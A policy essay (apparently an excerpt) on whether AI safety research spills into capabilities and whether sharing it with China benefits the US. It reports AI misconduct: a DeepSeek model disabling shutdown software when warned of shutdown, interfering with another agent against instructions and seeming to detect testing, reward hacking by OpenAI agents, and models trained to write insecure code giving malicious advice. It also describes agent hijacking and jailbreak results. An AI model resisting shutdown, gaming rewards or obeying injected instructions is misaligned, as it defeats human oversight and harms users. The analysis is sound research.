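Lack of money is the main weakness. Nick Corvino wrote in ChinaTalk in October 2026 that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs open to them. EconoTimes points out that published donation figures do not show how much reaches them. People who want to do this work in China will therefore usually need a job at a university, a state-backed institute or a company, where they will have less freedom to study topics their employers would rather avoid.

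### What comes back

American safety researchers already depend on Chinese models. A researcher who wants to retrain a model or examine its internals needs its trained parameters, or weights, which OpenAI and Anthropic keep private for their best systems. At least seven Chinese developers release capable open-weight models, according to *Red Lines* (2026), an American report that treats those models as a serious threat to national security.

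In February 2025 a team that included Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley, trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then sometimes gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. The team found this in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in a version of Qwen2.5, which other researchers could download and study to find out why. Later that year Anthropic published a method for finding the patterns inside a model that are associated with traits such as flattery, and tested it on a Qwen model and a Llama model.

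*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) reports that ordinary safety training raised a small Qwen2.5 model's score on a test of resistance to harmful requests from about 45 to 90, but lowered its score for following instructions from 64 to 57. An adjusted training method kept most of the safety gain and lost only about one point on instructions. Any American developer whose model becomes less useful after safety training could try the same adjustment.

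It is often hard to say which country's research an experiment uses. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) used a Chinese model, Qwen2.5, and a question set from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. The researchers had GPT-4o choose the better answers, then applied the Stanford formula. The model's score on a test of difficult requests rose from 18 to 52, and to 55 when they replaced GPT-4o with a judge of their own.

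Chinese training methods also reach American labs. In February 2024, DeepSeek published group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a simpler version of a reinforcement learning method that OpenAI had published in 2017. The older method needs an extra model to estimate how well the main model is likely to answer. With GRPO, the main model answers the same question several times, eight in Alibaba's case, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Alibaba used GRPO for Qwen2.5 by the end of 2024, and Ai2 used it in March 2025 to train its open model OLMo 2 32B. In August 2025, the National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia promised Ai2 $152 million to build open models for science, so American taxpayers now support a lab that has trained models with a Chinese method.

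DeepSeek developed GRPO, a method that American laboratories wanted to copy, which supports RAND's concession that the Chinese would probably discover most things eventually. But DeepSeek's engineers had read the American literature and started from OpenAI's work, so GRPO is poor evidence of what Chinese laboratories would have done without American research.

Chinese findings about safety are more scattered, though some are useful. In a June 2026 paper, Alibaba's Qwen team studied reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its developers intended. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were doing much the same thing. The team concluded that reward hacking is "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective", as quoted by Colville in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. If the team is right, American developers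 cannot expect a single fix to end the problem. Chinese researchers also published a flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and a patch for it, according to AI Safety in China. American and Chinese users can both install the patch.

Chinese companies disclose far less about their own products. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 Chinese model releases, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Americans can download a Chinese model and test it, but they seldom learn what its developers found before releasing it.

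American researchers may not always be able to download Chinese open models. Chinese officials have begun to debate, as American officials do, whether openness gives too much away. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on Xi Jinping's speech at the 2026 conference, one contributor noted media reports of coming limits on access to Chinese open models and wrote that it was unclear whether Beijing feared misaligned AI or the loss of its own know-how. China has since introduced export controls on AI, though Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* judged in late October that they did not mean the end of open-weight releases. If Beijing tightens the controls further, American safety researchers will lose some of the models most useful for their experiments, whatever Washington decides about publishing American research.

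## Does safety research also make AI systems more capable?

Some safety research does make AI systems more capable. Alibaba improved Qwen2.5's mathematics and coding with a formula that Stanford researchers had presented as a step towards safe AI. Bucknall and colleagues call such gains "capability externalities" and cite reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as an example. According to RAND, a method may serve both safety and capability from the start, engineers may use a safety tool to improve capabilities, or a discovery about how models work may suggest a better way to build them.

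Bucknall and colleagues also distinguish research that advances the frontier of AI from research that helps a rival catch up. Publishing a method that every American company already uses does not advance the frontier, but it may help a Chinese company that had not thought of it.

### How RLHF makes a model more useful

After its first round of training, a language model has learned only to predict which words come next in ordinary text. Someone who asks it how to recover a rental deposit may get more questions, because on a tenants' forum one question often follows another. The model may have been trained on thousands of good letters to landlords and be able to write one, but it hasn't yet been trained to offer one when a tenant asks for help.

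RLHF teaches it that. Engineers usually begin by training the model on good answers that people have written, and then train the reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. The gap between two of its scores predicts which answer people will choose. If a clear letter scores 3 and a vague one scores 1, the reward model expects people to pick the clear letter about 88% of the time. In the last stage, the engineers adjust the main model to make this quantity as large as possible:

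average reward − β × drift

Drift measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, usually the version that entered this last stage. For a single answer, drift is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely that answer has become. The model's overall drift is the average over the answers it writes. Engineers choose the number β, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference copy.

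They need the penalty because the reward model only estimates what people want. Suppose it overrates sympathy and gives 5 to a letter made up entirely of apologies and reassurance. The original model almost never wrote such letters, so a model that writes them regularly might be 1,000 times more likely to do so. With β at 0.5, the penalty subtracts about 3.5 points and leaves the letter with 1.5. The clear letter, which has become only twice as likely, loses about 0.3 and keeps 2.7, so training favours it.

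Neither part of the formula mentions safety, so the same training can reward correct code as readily as caution.

OpenAI's paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) presented RLHF as progress on making models act as their users intend. Hired judges preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When OpenAI applied the same training to a model of GPT-3's size, the judges preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. That figure fell to 71% when the researchers included a few worked examples in GPT-3's instructions.

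So a user who wrote better instructions could have had part of the gain without RLHF. But RLHF greatly increased usable ability, which matters most for competition between countries. A company cannot sell an ability that its customers don't know how to reach, and an army cannot rely on one. A sceptic could say that RLHF added no capability at all, because the small model surely did not know more than one over a hundred times its size and the judges simply liked its answers better. That is a fair point if capability means only knowledge.

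Anthropic's work shows that developers can train a model to be helpful without also training it to be harmless. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) compares models trained only to be helpful with models trained to be both helpful and harmless. Testers found it far easier to provoke the purely helpful models into bad behaviour. The others were still very helpful and did much less harm. A developer who copies the method can therefore collect only the helpfulness data.

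Anthropic was responding to a common worry that alignment training would make models perform worse. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had already found, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, that modest alignment measures did not compromise the performance of large models, and that the benefits grew with model size. This was encouraging for anyone who wanted companies to adopt alignment methods, but it also means that a rival has a commercial reason to adopt them, whatever it thinks about safety.

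### From checking the reasoning to better mathematics

A reward model that scores only final answers can reward bad reasoning. Suppose a model has to work out the pay for 6 hours at $12 and 2 hours at $18. It writes that 6 × 12 is 70 and 2 × 18 is 38, then adds them to get $108. The answer is correct because the two mistakes cancel out, so the reward model gives it full marks. A reward model that checks each step would catch the mistake in the first line.

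Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI compared these two kinds of grader in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They paid people to label about 800,000 individual steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems, and trained a reward model to estimate the probability that each step was correct. The model scored a whole solution by multiplying these probabilities. Three steps rated at 95% each give a score of 86%, but if one of them is rated at 30%, the score falls to 27%.

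The researchers then had a version of GPT-4 write many solutions to each test problem, and the reward model chose one. With step-by-step grading, the chosen solution was right for 78.2% of 500 competition problems from a set called MATH. They also tried 234 questions from recent American school exams and mathematics contests, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training. The chosen solution was right for 72.9% of these with step-by-step grading, 63.8% with a grader trained on final answers, and 61.3% with a majority vote among the solutions.

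Lightman and colleagues gave reasons of oversight as well as accuracy for rewarding each step of a model's reasoning. People can follow the reasoning more easily when a model has learned to reason in steps they approve of. Rewarding only the outcome may teach a model to reach it in ways that nobody intended, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Safer methods sometimes reduce performance, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. Here the safer method performed better, so the researchers described the tax as negative and hoped that this would encourage companies to adopt the method. They did not know whether the result would hold outside mathematics. They also deliberately did not try to improve the GPT-4 model that wrote the solutions, so they had shown a better way to choose solutions but had not yet trained a model to write better ones.

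Others took that step within seven months. In *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a team from Peking University, DeepSeek and other institutions removed the most expensive part, the human labelling. To label a step, they had a model finish the solution from that point eight times, and counted the step as good if any attempt reached the known answer. They then trained other models with a reward at every step, using a drift penalty of the kind described above with β set to 0.04.

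Their method raised the score of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Rewarding the same model only for final answers, the ordinary approach, raised its scores to 81.8% and 31.3%. The step-by-step rewards therefore added about two points on each test, less than half of the total gain.

The oversight had also largely disappeared. OpenAI's labellers judged whether a step was correct and reasonable, whereas Wang and colleagues checked only whether the right answer could still be reached from it. In the pay example, their procedure would approve the line "6 × 12 is 70" if even one of the eight continuations happened to make the second mistake too. They kept the part of the idea that improved scores but gave up much of what had made it attractive for safety. That was a sensible choice for a team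 trying to improve a model's mathematics, and they claimed no other purpose.

Later work suggests that the spillover had limits. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that step-by-step graders typically fail on mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on their scores can learn to exploit their quirks without reasoning any better. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), researchers have since extended the approach to agents, but they often can't tell whether a single action was right and have to estimate this from how the task turned out. Step-by-step grading started a productive line of research, but it probably doesn't explain much of the mathematical skill that models have gained since 2023.

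### What induction heads did for model design

A language model has many units, called attention heads, that let it look back at earlier words while it predicts the next one. Researchers at Anthropic found that some of these heads work in pairs to continue patterns.

Suppose an email mentions Ms Okonkwo near the top and later reaches the word "Ms" again. One head has already recorded, for each word, the word before it, so the record for "Okonkwo" is "Ms". A second head searches for a word with that record, finds "Okonkwo", and makes the model more likely to write it next. The researchers named this second head an induction head.

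Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads, a type of attention head, may account for most of a model's ability to learn from the text in front of it, as when a user shows it three translated sentences and asks for a fourth. They studied 34 models during training and switched off individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. In small models, this ability dropped sharply when they removed the induction heads. For large models they had mainly correlations, and they called their evidence preliminary. They hoped that understanding models' internal structure would help researchers fix safety problems systematically and anticipate new ones.

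Other researchers wanted a replacement for attention that needed less computation. Attention compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. The existing alternatives were faster on long texts but worse at language. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the induction-head research to find out why. They gave small models a string of arbitrary symbols in which a special marker appeared early, followed by a letter. When the marker appeared again at the end, the model had to produce the same letter. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time. Attention scored 100%, while two of the existing alternatives scored 35.6% and 6.8%.

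Fu and colleagues concluded that the alternatives to attention could not remember what came after a particular event or compare words across a text. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. It scored 100% on the marker test and also improved on the older alternatives at predicting ordinary text. On a standard measure of that skill, where lower is better, H3 scored 21.0, the older alternatives scored 24.0 and 24.9, and a model built on attention scored 20.6. A hybrid that kept two attention layers reached 19.6, and hybrids of this kind could generate text 2.4 times as fast as ordinary models.

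In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) extended the same tests and used them to design another replacement for attention, called Hyena. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched an attention-based model with 20% less computation in training. On texts of 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention. Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, helped design Hyena.

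RAND points out that greater efficiency does not make AI systems safer, but it does make them easier to build for developers with fewer resources, including Chinese developers who cannot buy the best chips. If Hyena's saving held for large models, a laboratory could do about 25% more training on the same hardware. That is far from certain, because the researchers tested Hyena on language only in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

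Who funded the two stages also matters for American policy. Anthropic, a private company, did the interpretability research on induction heads. Fu and colleagues, who turned it into a faster design, acknowledge support from the NSF, the Office of Naval Research, the National Institutes of Health and the Defense Department. A policy of withholding all federally funded interpretability research would not have covered the discovery. To stop the spillover, Washington would have had to withhold work on model design that nobody had labelled as safety research.

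Many people in the field would say, with good reason, that H3 is an exception and that interpretability has changed very little about how companies build models. RAND worries about spillover but counts only "a few cases" of interpretability inspiring new designs. The mathematics behind H3 came from earlier work on signals such as audio. Interpretability contributed a test that showed where the older designs went wrong, but an engineer could have written a similar test without knowing about induction heads. The best version of H3 also kept some attention.

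The family of designs survived, however. Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, went on to co-design Mamba, its best-known descendant, and Nvidia combined Mamba with attention in its 2025 Nemotron Nano 2 models. Anthropic's discovery probably accounts for a small part of that success, though it is hard to say how much. Other recent interpretability work has less to do with how capable models are. Anthropic's 2025 method for finding the patterns behind traits such as flattery would help a developer change a model's manner more than its ability. Interpretability can also help people weaken a model's safeguards by showing how they work inside the model.

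The sceptics seem to be right about the record so far, but it is a weaker guide to the future for interpretability than for preference training. A developer can see in advance that a better way to train on preferences will improve its product, but readers of the induction-head paper in 2022 could not easily have predicted H3. A deeper understanding of how large models reason might help designers much more.

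### Do safety tests measure safety?

These cases show that spillover happens, but not how common it is. A study from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, offers an indirect measure. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether models score better on safety tests simply because they are more capable. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

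The researchers gave 26 chat models 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined the results into the single weighted score that best separated the models, which captured about 71% of the variation among them. Then they ranked the models by this score and by each safety test, and measured how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means that the order is the same, zero means that the two are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety. The researchers counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

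| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, in research on supervising very capable AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally in decisions | 33.2% |
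| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round a model's rules | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety tests studied largely measured capability. One of them, TruthfulQA, is in Shanghai AI Lab's evaluation platform, so a Chinese model that scores well on it may just be a capable model. Some problems got worse as models became more capable. The models flattered users more and knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

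The study shows that a researcher can succeed on many of these tests by making the model smarter. It does not show that safety research makes a model more capable, because it compared different models with one another. Ren and colleagues complain that capability gains were already being counted as progress in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. In their view, researchers increasingly used the term for step-by-step feedback and better mathematics scores.

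The negative correlations are more encouraging. More capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks, so a method that improves resistance is probably adding something that capability alone does not. A low correlation does not rule out spillover, though, because the method might still make a model more capable in some way that the 12 ability tests miss.

The results are also dated, because the strongest models in the study included Llama-3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, and developers have changed their safety training since then. A more direct check is to apply a safety method to one model and measure both its safety and its usefulness before and after. The 2026 experiment on a small Qwen2.5 model did this, and ordinary safety training made the model somewhat less useful. One small model can't settle the question, but the result is consistent with Anthropic's finding that harmlessness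 needs its own training.

Ren and colleagues did not cover interpretability or the detection of unusual behaviour because those areas lacked well-established tests. Any ranking of those areas has to be based on how the methods work.

### Which subfields spill over most?

Evaluations vary more than any other subfield in how much they could improve capabilities. RAND gives the example of a test of whether an AI system can help attack computers, which a developer could also use to train the system to attack them. How practical this is depends on the form of the test. A published list of questions is modestly useful for training, and a published score is almost useless. But ExploitGym, which OpenAI's agents were attempting in July 2026, is the kind of test that would suit training. If a program can check whether an attempt succeeded, an engineer can use the result as the reward in reinforcement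 learning, without human judges. Bucknall and colleagues therefore rate evaluations as harder for rivals to cooperate on than methods of verifying claims about AI systems, which mostly confirm what a developer already knows.

Robustness research is similarly mixed. Scores on older tests that used confusing or misspelt text correlated closely with capability, by up to 81.5%, so methods that raise those scores may well make a model better in general. Resistance to jailbreaks did not correlate with capability, and improving it makes a model harder to misuse but no better at mathematics.

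Monitoring means watching what a system does while it runs and raising an alarm or stopping it when something looks wrong. It doesn't change the model. It helps developers mainly indirectly, because a company that can catch an agent's mistakes may be willing to give it more work. Engineers could also train a model on the alarms, which would turn the monitor into another reward model with the same potential for spillover into capabilities.

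The ranking below is a judgement based on these mechanisms and cases. Preference training clearly belongs at the top, but the order of evaluations and interpretability is open to argument. Evaluations improve capabilities more predictably, while a single interpretability finding could matter more. Most of AI Forge's fifteen problems fall in the lower part of the table because DARPA chose to focus on interpretability, control and robustness. The exceptions are problems that involve training a model to behave differently, such as teaching it when to ask for guidance, which would also make it a better assistant.

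| Rank | Subfield | Likely spillover | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preference training, including step-by-step grading | High | It changes the model directly, it works for any goal, and users notice the improvement at once |
| 2 | Evaluations | Medium, and high for exercises that a program can grade | Developers can train on the exercises; questions and scores alone reveal less |
| 3 | Interpretability | Low so far, but hard to predict | One discovery helped the designers of H3 and Hyena, though most of their mathematics came from elsewhere |
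| 4 | Robustness | Low for resistance to jailbreaks, higher for handling confusing text | More capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks, so the two skills seem largely separate |
| 5 | Monitoring | Lowest | It leaves the model unchanged, and the gain comes mainly from being able to use the model more widely |

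## Does the United States gain when Chinese AI becomes safer?

Some safety research also makes AI more capable, so people who want to publish it have to show that Americans benefit when Chinese systems become safer. They usually argue that safety knowledge is a global public good.

Economists call a good public if it is non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can keep others from using it. A lighthouse is a public good because one ship's use of the beam leaves it just as bright for the next, and the keeper cannot hide it from a captain who has not paid. An alignment method is also non-rival, since Stanford can still use its formula after an engineer in Hangzhou trains a model with it. But the method is excludable until somebody publishes it, because a company can keep it on its own servers and a government can classify it. It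 becomes a public good only once somebody publishes it, so calling it one does not settle whether anybody should.

### The lowest sea wall

In 1983 the American economist Jack Hirshleifer sorted public goods by how people's separate efforts combine. His example of a weakest-link good was a round island where each owner builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. A storm floods the whole island through the lowest stretch, so the least careful owner determines how well everyone is protected. His example of a best-shot good was a city with several batteries firing at one incoming missile. The city survives if any battery hits the missile, so only the best one matters.

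Alignment knowledge is mostly a best-shot good. If one group finds a reliable way to tell when a model is hiding its intentions, other groups don't have to rediscover it, although each will need some skill to apply it. Safe deployment is closer to a weakest-link good, at least for accidents that spread. If a poorly controlled agent in Shenzhen began copying itself onto computers around the world, excellent monitoring of another company's agents in Seattle would not stop it.

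The island example also shows why a selfish country might give its safety research away. An owner whose sea wall is already higher than his neighbour's gains nothing by raising it further, so he would do better to give the stones to his neighbour, whether or not he likes him. But stones for a sea wall have few other uses, while safety research can also make a model more capable. Alibaba, for example, used Stanford's formula to improve its model's mathematics.

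The argument also applies only to harms that cross borders. If a Chinese chatbot gives a student in Chengdu bad advice about her medicine, Americans are no worse off.

### What a safer China might be worth

Invented figures can illustrate how large the benefit could be. Suppose that American systems have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe with worldwide effects, that Chinese systems have a 10% chance, and that neither event makes the other more or less likely. The chance of avoiding both is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, so the chance of at least one is 14.5%.

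| Illustrative case | Risk from US systems | Risk from Chinese systems | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Only Chinese systems become safer | 5% | 6% | 10.7% |
| Only US systems become safer | 1% | 10% | 10.9% |
| Both become safer | 1% | 6% | 6.9% |

Cutting the Chinese risk by four percentage points lowers the total risk by 3.8 points, while an equal cut to the American risk lowers it by 3.6. Even if American engineers eliminated their own risk, Americans would still face the 10% risk from China.

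The two risks would not be independent if, for example, developers in both countries relied on the same faulty monitor. The catastrophes would then tend to coincide, and the chance of at least one would be lower than in the table. But the cut in the Chinese figure would still reduce that chance by about four points.

The more doubtful assumption is that American publication would reduce the Chinese risk from 10% to 6%. If the chance of that is only one in four, the expected gain shrinks from 3.8 points to just under one point. It shrinks further if Chinese researchers would soon have found the method themselves, or if developers take more risks once their systems are safer.

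### The case for sharing

Scientists from both countries have made the public-good argument together. Senior Chinese and Western researchers have met since 2023 through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At the September 2024 meeting in Venice, participants called for AI safety to be recognized as a global public good. Several leading participants in the dialogues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, also sit on the committee that steers the Singapore Consensus.

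The second Singapore Consensus, which followed a conference in May 2026, identifies "areas of mutual interest" where rivals risk little by working together. These are certain risk evaluations, risk-management standards and ways of verifying claims about AI systems. Casper and Mindermann compare this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but collaborate on safety information and standards. They add that a few well-publicised accidents anywhere can make people everywhere afraid of a technology. If they are right, American companies could lose customers after a Chinese AI disaster even if it harmed nobody outside China.

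The comparison leaves out the regulators, who can ground an unsafe aircraft. No international body has that power over AI models, and the companies that most need persuading may not have taken part. The 2026 list of contributors includes nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), whose models have worried American testers most.

The Chinese government uses similar language. In September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman called AI a "precious asset shared by all humanity" and said that no country could develop effective solutions alone, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The statement is weak evidence of Chinese intentions, because a country that is behind in AI has an interest in describing the technology as shared.

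*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, goes further and urges governments to publish their alignment methods in full, including code, training procedures and tests, while keeping control of capabilities. It argues that the United States would give up very little of its lead ("one second of lead time") and greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. It reasons that alignment methods only help a country control its own AI systems, not train bigger models, win wars or build better products, so a rival who copies them gains nothing to use against the United States.

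That is too strong as a general claim, given the Pentagon's interest in this research and what Alibaba and DeepSeek did with it. The essay concedes that RLHF improves both safety and capability. For such methods, it proposes leaving out the details that matter for capability and accepting a small downside where that is impossible. Its claim is more plausible for the methods it considers mostly alignment, such as interpretability tools and monitoring, although it also includes evaluations, some of which developers can train on.

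The essay also claims that keeping a method secret would not change the risk of someone losing control. In the example above, a secret method that made only American systems safer would still cut the total risk from 14.5% to 10.9%. Publishing it would cut the risk to 6.9%, but only if Chinese developers used it too. To address this, the essay proposes international inspections modelled on those for nuclear material, which rivals would accept because each wants the others' systems to be safe. The United States would need China's cooperation to arrange these inspections, whereas it can publish a method on its own.

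### What testers found in Chinese models

If developers readily put published research into practice, Chinese models would behave about as well as American ones, perhaps after a delay. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Some of its tests concerned agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. For example, an agent sorting a user's email might read a message that says "send the saved passwords to this address" and send them.

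NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions. When testers used a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The US government had an interest in this result. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in the same announcement, called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

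Independent testers found much the same in a later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tried to make it help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. Attackers with little skill got round its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area. CAISI (2026) also evaluated V4 Pro but reported only on its capability and cost, so its evaluation cannot confirm these results.

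Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The testers gave agents a simulated workspace and planted malicious instructions in its emails, calendar entries and documents. They used the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each situation, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system kept devising new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American models whose weights are private.

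GLM-5.2's refusals depended on how testers framed a request. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them, even when testers added the best of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused none of CAISI's ten exercises in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, which had no openly malicious wording. The model answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

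Some Americans benefit from that permissiveness, probably including Hugging Face when it investigated the July attack.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is more capable and, in the one area that testers examined, no more cautious. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published days before the company planned to release the weights, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institutes concluded only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended organisations by itself once someone gives it initial access. That is still a risk for American dentists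 and school districts, because criminals anywhere can download the model.

These results partly reflect how companies release their models. A company that runs its own model can screen requests, watch for abuse and ban users, but it loses those tools when people download the weights and run the model themselves. In the GLM-5.2 study, CAISI tested American models with such protections on and Chinese models without them, because that is how people would normally use them. Part of the gap would therefore remain even if Chinese engineers knew everything that American engineers know. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) adds that anyone with the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

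Chinese testers have found problems too. In July 2025 CAICT, a state research institute, rated nine of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI as medium risk and four as lower risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT has kept most of its detailed results anonymous.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety company whose core members come from Tsinghua University, was more open. Its tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash appear in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The new model behaved better than earlier V4 models in several of the 34 evaluations, including blackmail scenarios. But when testers warned it of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when they explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise it was being tested,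 so it may behave differently in normal use.

Chinese companies rate worse on safety practice than on the best of these tests. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 Chinese releases, but only nine had them at or before launch. According to The Indian Express, no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable count for American companies, and Chinese companies may run tests they don't publish.

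In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded the safety practices of seven companies. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI both received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's C+. The grades partly reflect how much each company publishes about itself.

American evidence about Chinese models may also become scarcer. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained in August that CAISI had lost two leaders since April and had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on Chinese censorship. He also asked the commerce secretary about reports that CAISI had been unable to publish some assessments.

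### Missing knowledge or missing incentives?

DeepSeek's engineers may not have known how to do better, or may not have had enough reason to. Publishing American research can help only with the first problem. The clearest evidence for the second is the jailbreak that Struppek and colleagues used. It was publicly available, attackers had developed it for V4 Pro's predecessor, and it worked on V4 Pro without changes. DeepSeek may not have known how to stop the attack, but it could have tested for it.

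Z.ai also shows that a Chinese company can do better. It had access to the same public research as DeepSeek, and its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, so strong resistance to hijacking evidently does not require an American company's budget. Z.ai may have had a better reason to work on it, since business customers will not keep an agent that leaks their passwords. Nobody has shown that Z.ai learned the methods from American papers.

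Chinese companies respond to the incentives they have. CAISI (2025) found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when tested in Chinese and 7% when tested in English. Part of the difference may come from the Chinese text the model learned from, but the state also enforces its content rules. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, writes that most new public-facing models must pass a battery of tests before release. China's AI safety framework mentions models that deceive their evaluators or bypass safety controls, but it imposes no mandatory requirements based on a model's capabilities.

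Casper and Mindermann similarly argue that, across the industry, better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Their clearest example is sexual images of children, where they consider the science comparatively mature and say progress now depends on standards and adoption. American companies have weak incentives too. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing severe risks in 2025, but most such efforts remain voluntary, according to Bengio and colleagues.

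A lack of knowledge matters more with agents that do whatever it takes to finish a job. In Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, Fangcun's chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, said that reinforcement learning can lead a model to strategies its developers never anticipated, and that training alone cannot make it safe. OpenAI had the same problem in July. Nobody in either country has a dependable solution, so a good American paper on the problem would teach Chinese developers something new.

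They would also have their own reasons to use it. In one of Fangcun's tests, the DeepSeek model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, even though testers had told it not to interfere. A company that runs many agents on the same servers would want to prevent that. Chinese officials are also paying more attention to cyberattacks and runaway systems, although Chan reports that Chinese companies still think rapid AI self-improvement is a long way off.

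How much Americans gain depends on what the research protects against. Publishing better ways to train models to refuse harmful requests would probably change little, because many developers neglect the methods they already have and criminals can remove the refusals from a downloaded model. Publishing methods for controlling agents offers more, because developers want those methods to work and a failure could spread abroad.

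Filtering dangerous material out of training data falls between the two. Casper and Mindermann consider it the hardest safeguard to remove from a released model, which makes it unusually valuable to Americans when the model is Chinese. But filtering is extra work for a laboratory, and the harm it prevents would mostly fall on other people, so a published paper may not be enough to get a laboratory to do it without a rule or a customer's demand.

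## Could safer Chinese AI leave the United States worse off?

Americans would gain less from safer Chinese systems if Chinese organisations responded by using AI more, or using it where mistakes do more damage. The Chinese government could also do more deliberate harm with AI that reliably obeyed it.

### Better brakes, faster driving

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure makes an activity seem less dangerous. A driver with new brakes may follow the lorry in front more closely.

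RAND's January 2025 commentary makes this point about China. It favours regular contact with Chinese experts, because governments that may need each other's help in an AI emergency should get to know each other first. But it warns that sharing technical methods could hurt the United States, because organisations will put controllable AI into sensitive civilian and military work that they would otherwise keep it out of. China could become a stronger competitor. Its armed forces might adopt slightly safer but still unreliable systems, one of which might start a crisis. An accident in an important industry might also spread beyond China. American officials withheld nuclear launch controls from Pakistan partly out of a similar fear.

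Suppose, using invented figures, that Chinese organisations put AI agents in charge of 100 ports, power stations and other sensitive sites, and each agent has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident. The expected number of accidents is 10. A method published in America then cuts the risk per agent to 6%.

| Sites run by AI | Risk at each site | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 100, before the method | 10% | 10 |
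| 100 | 6% | 6 |
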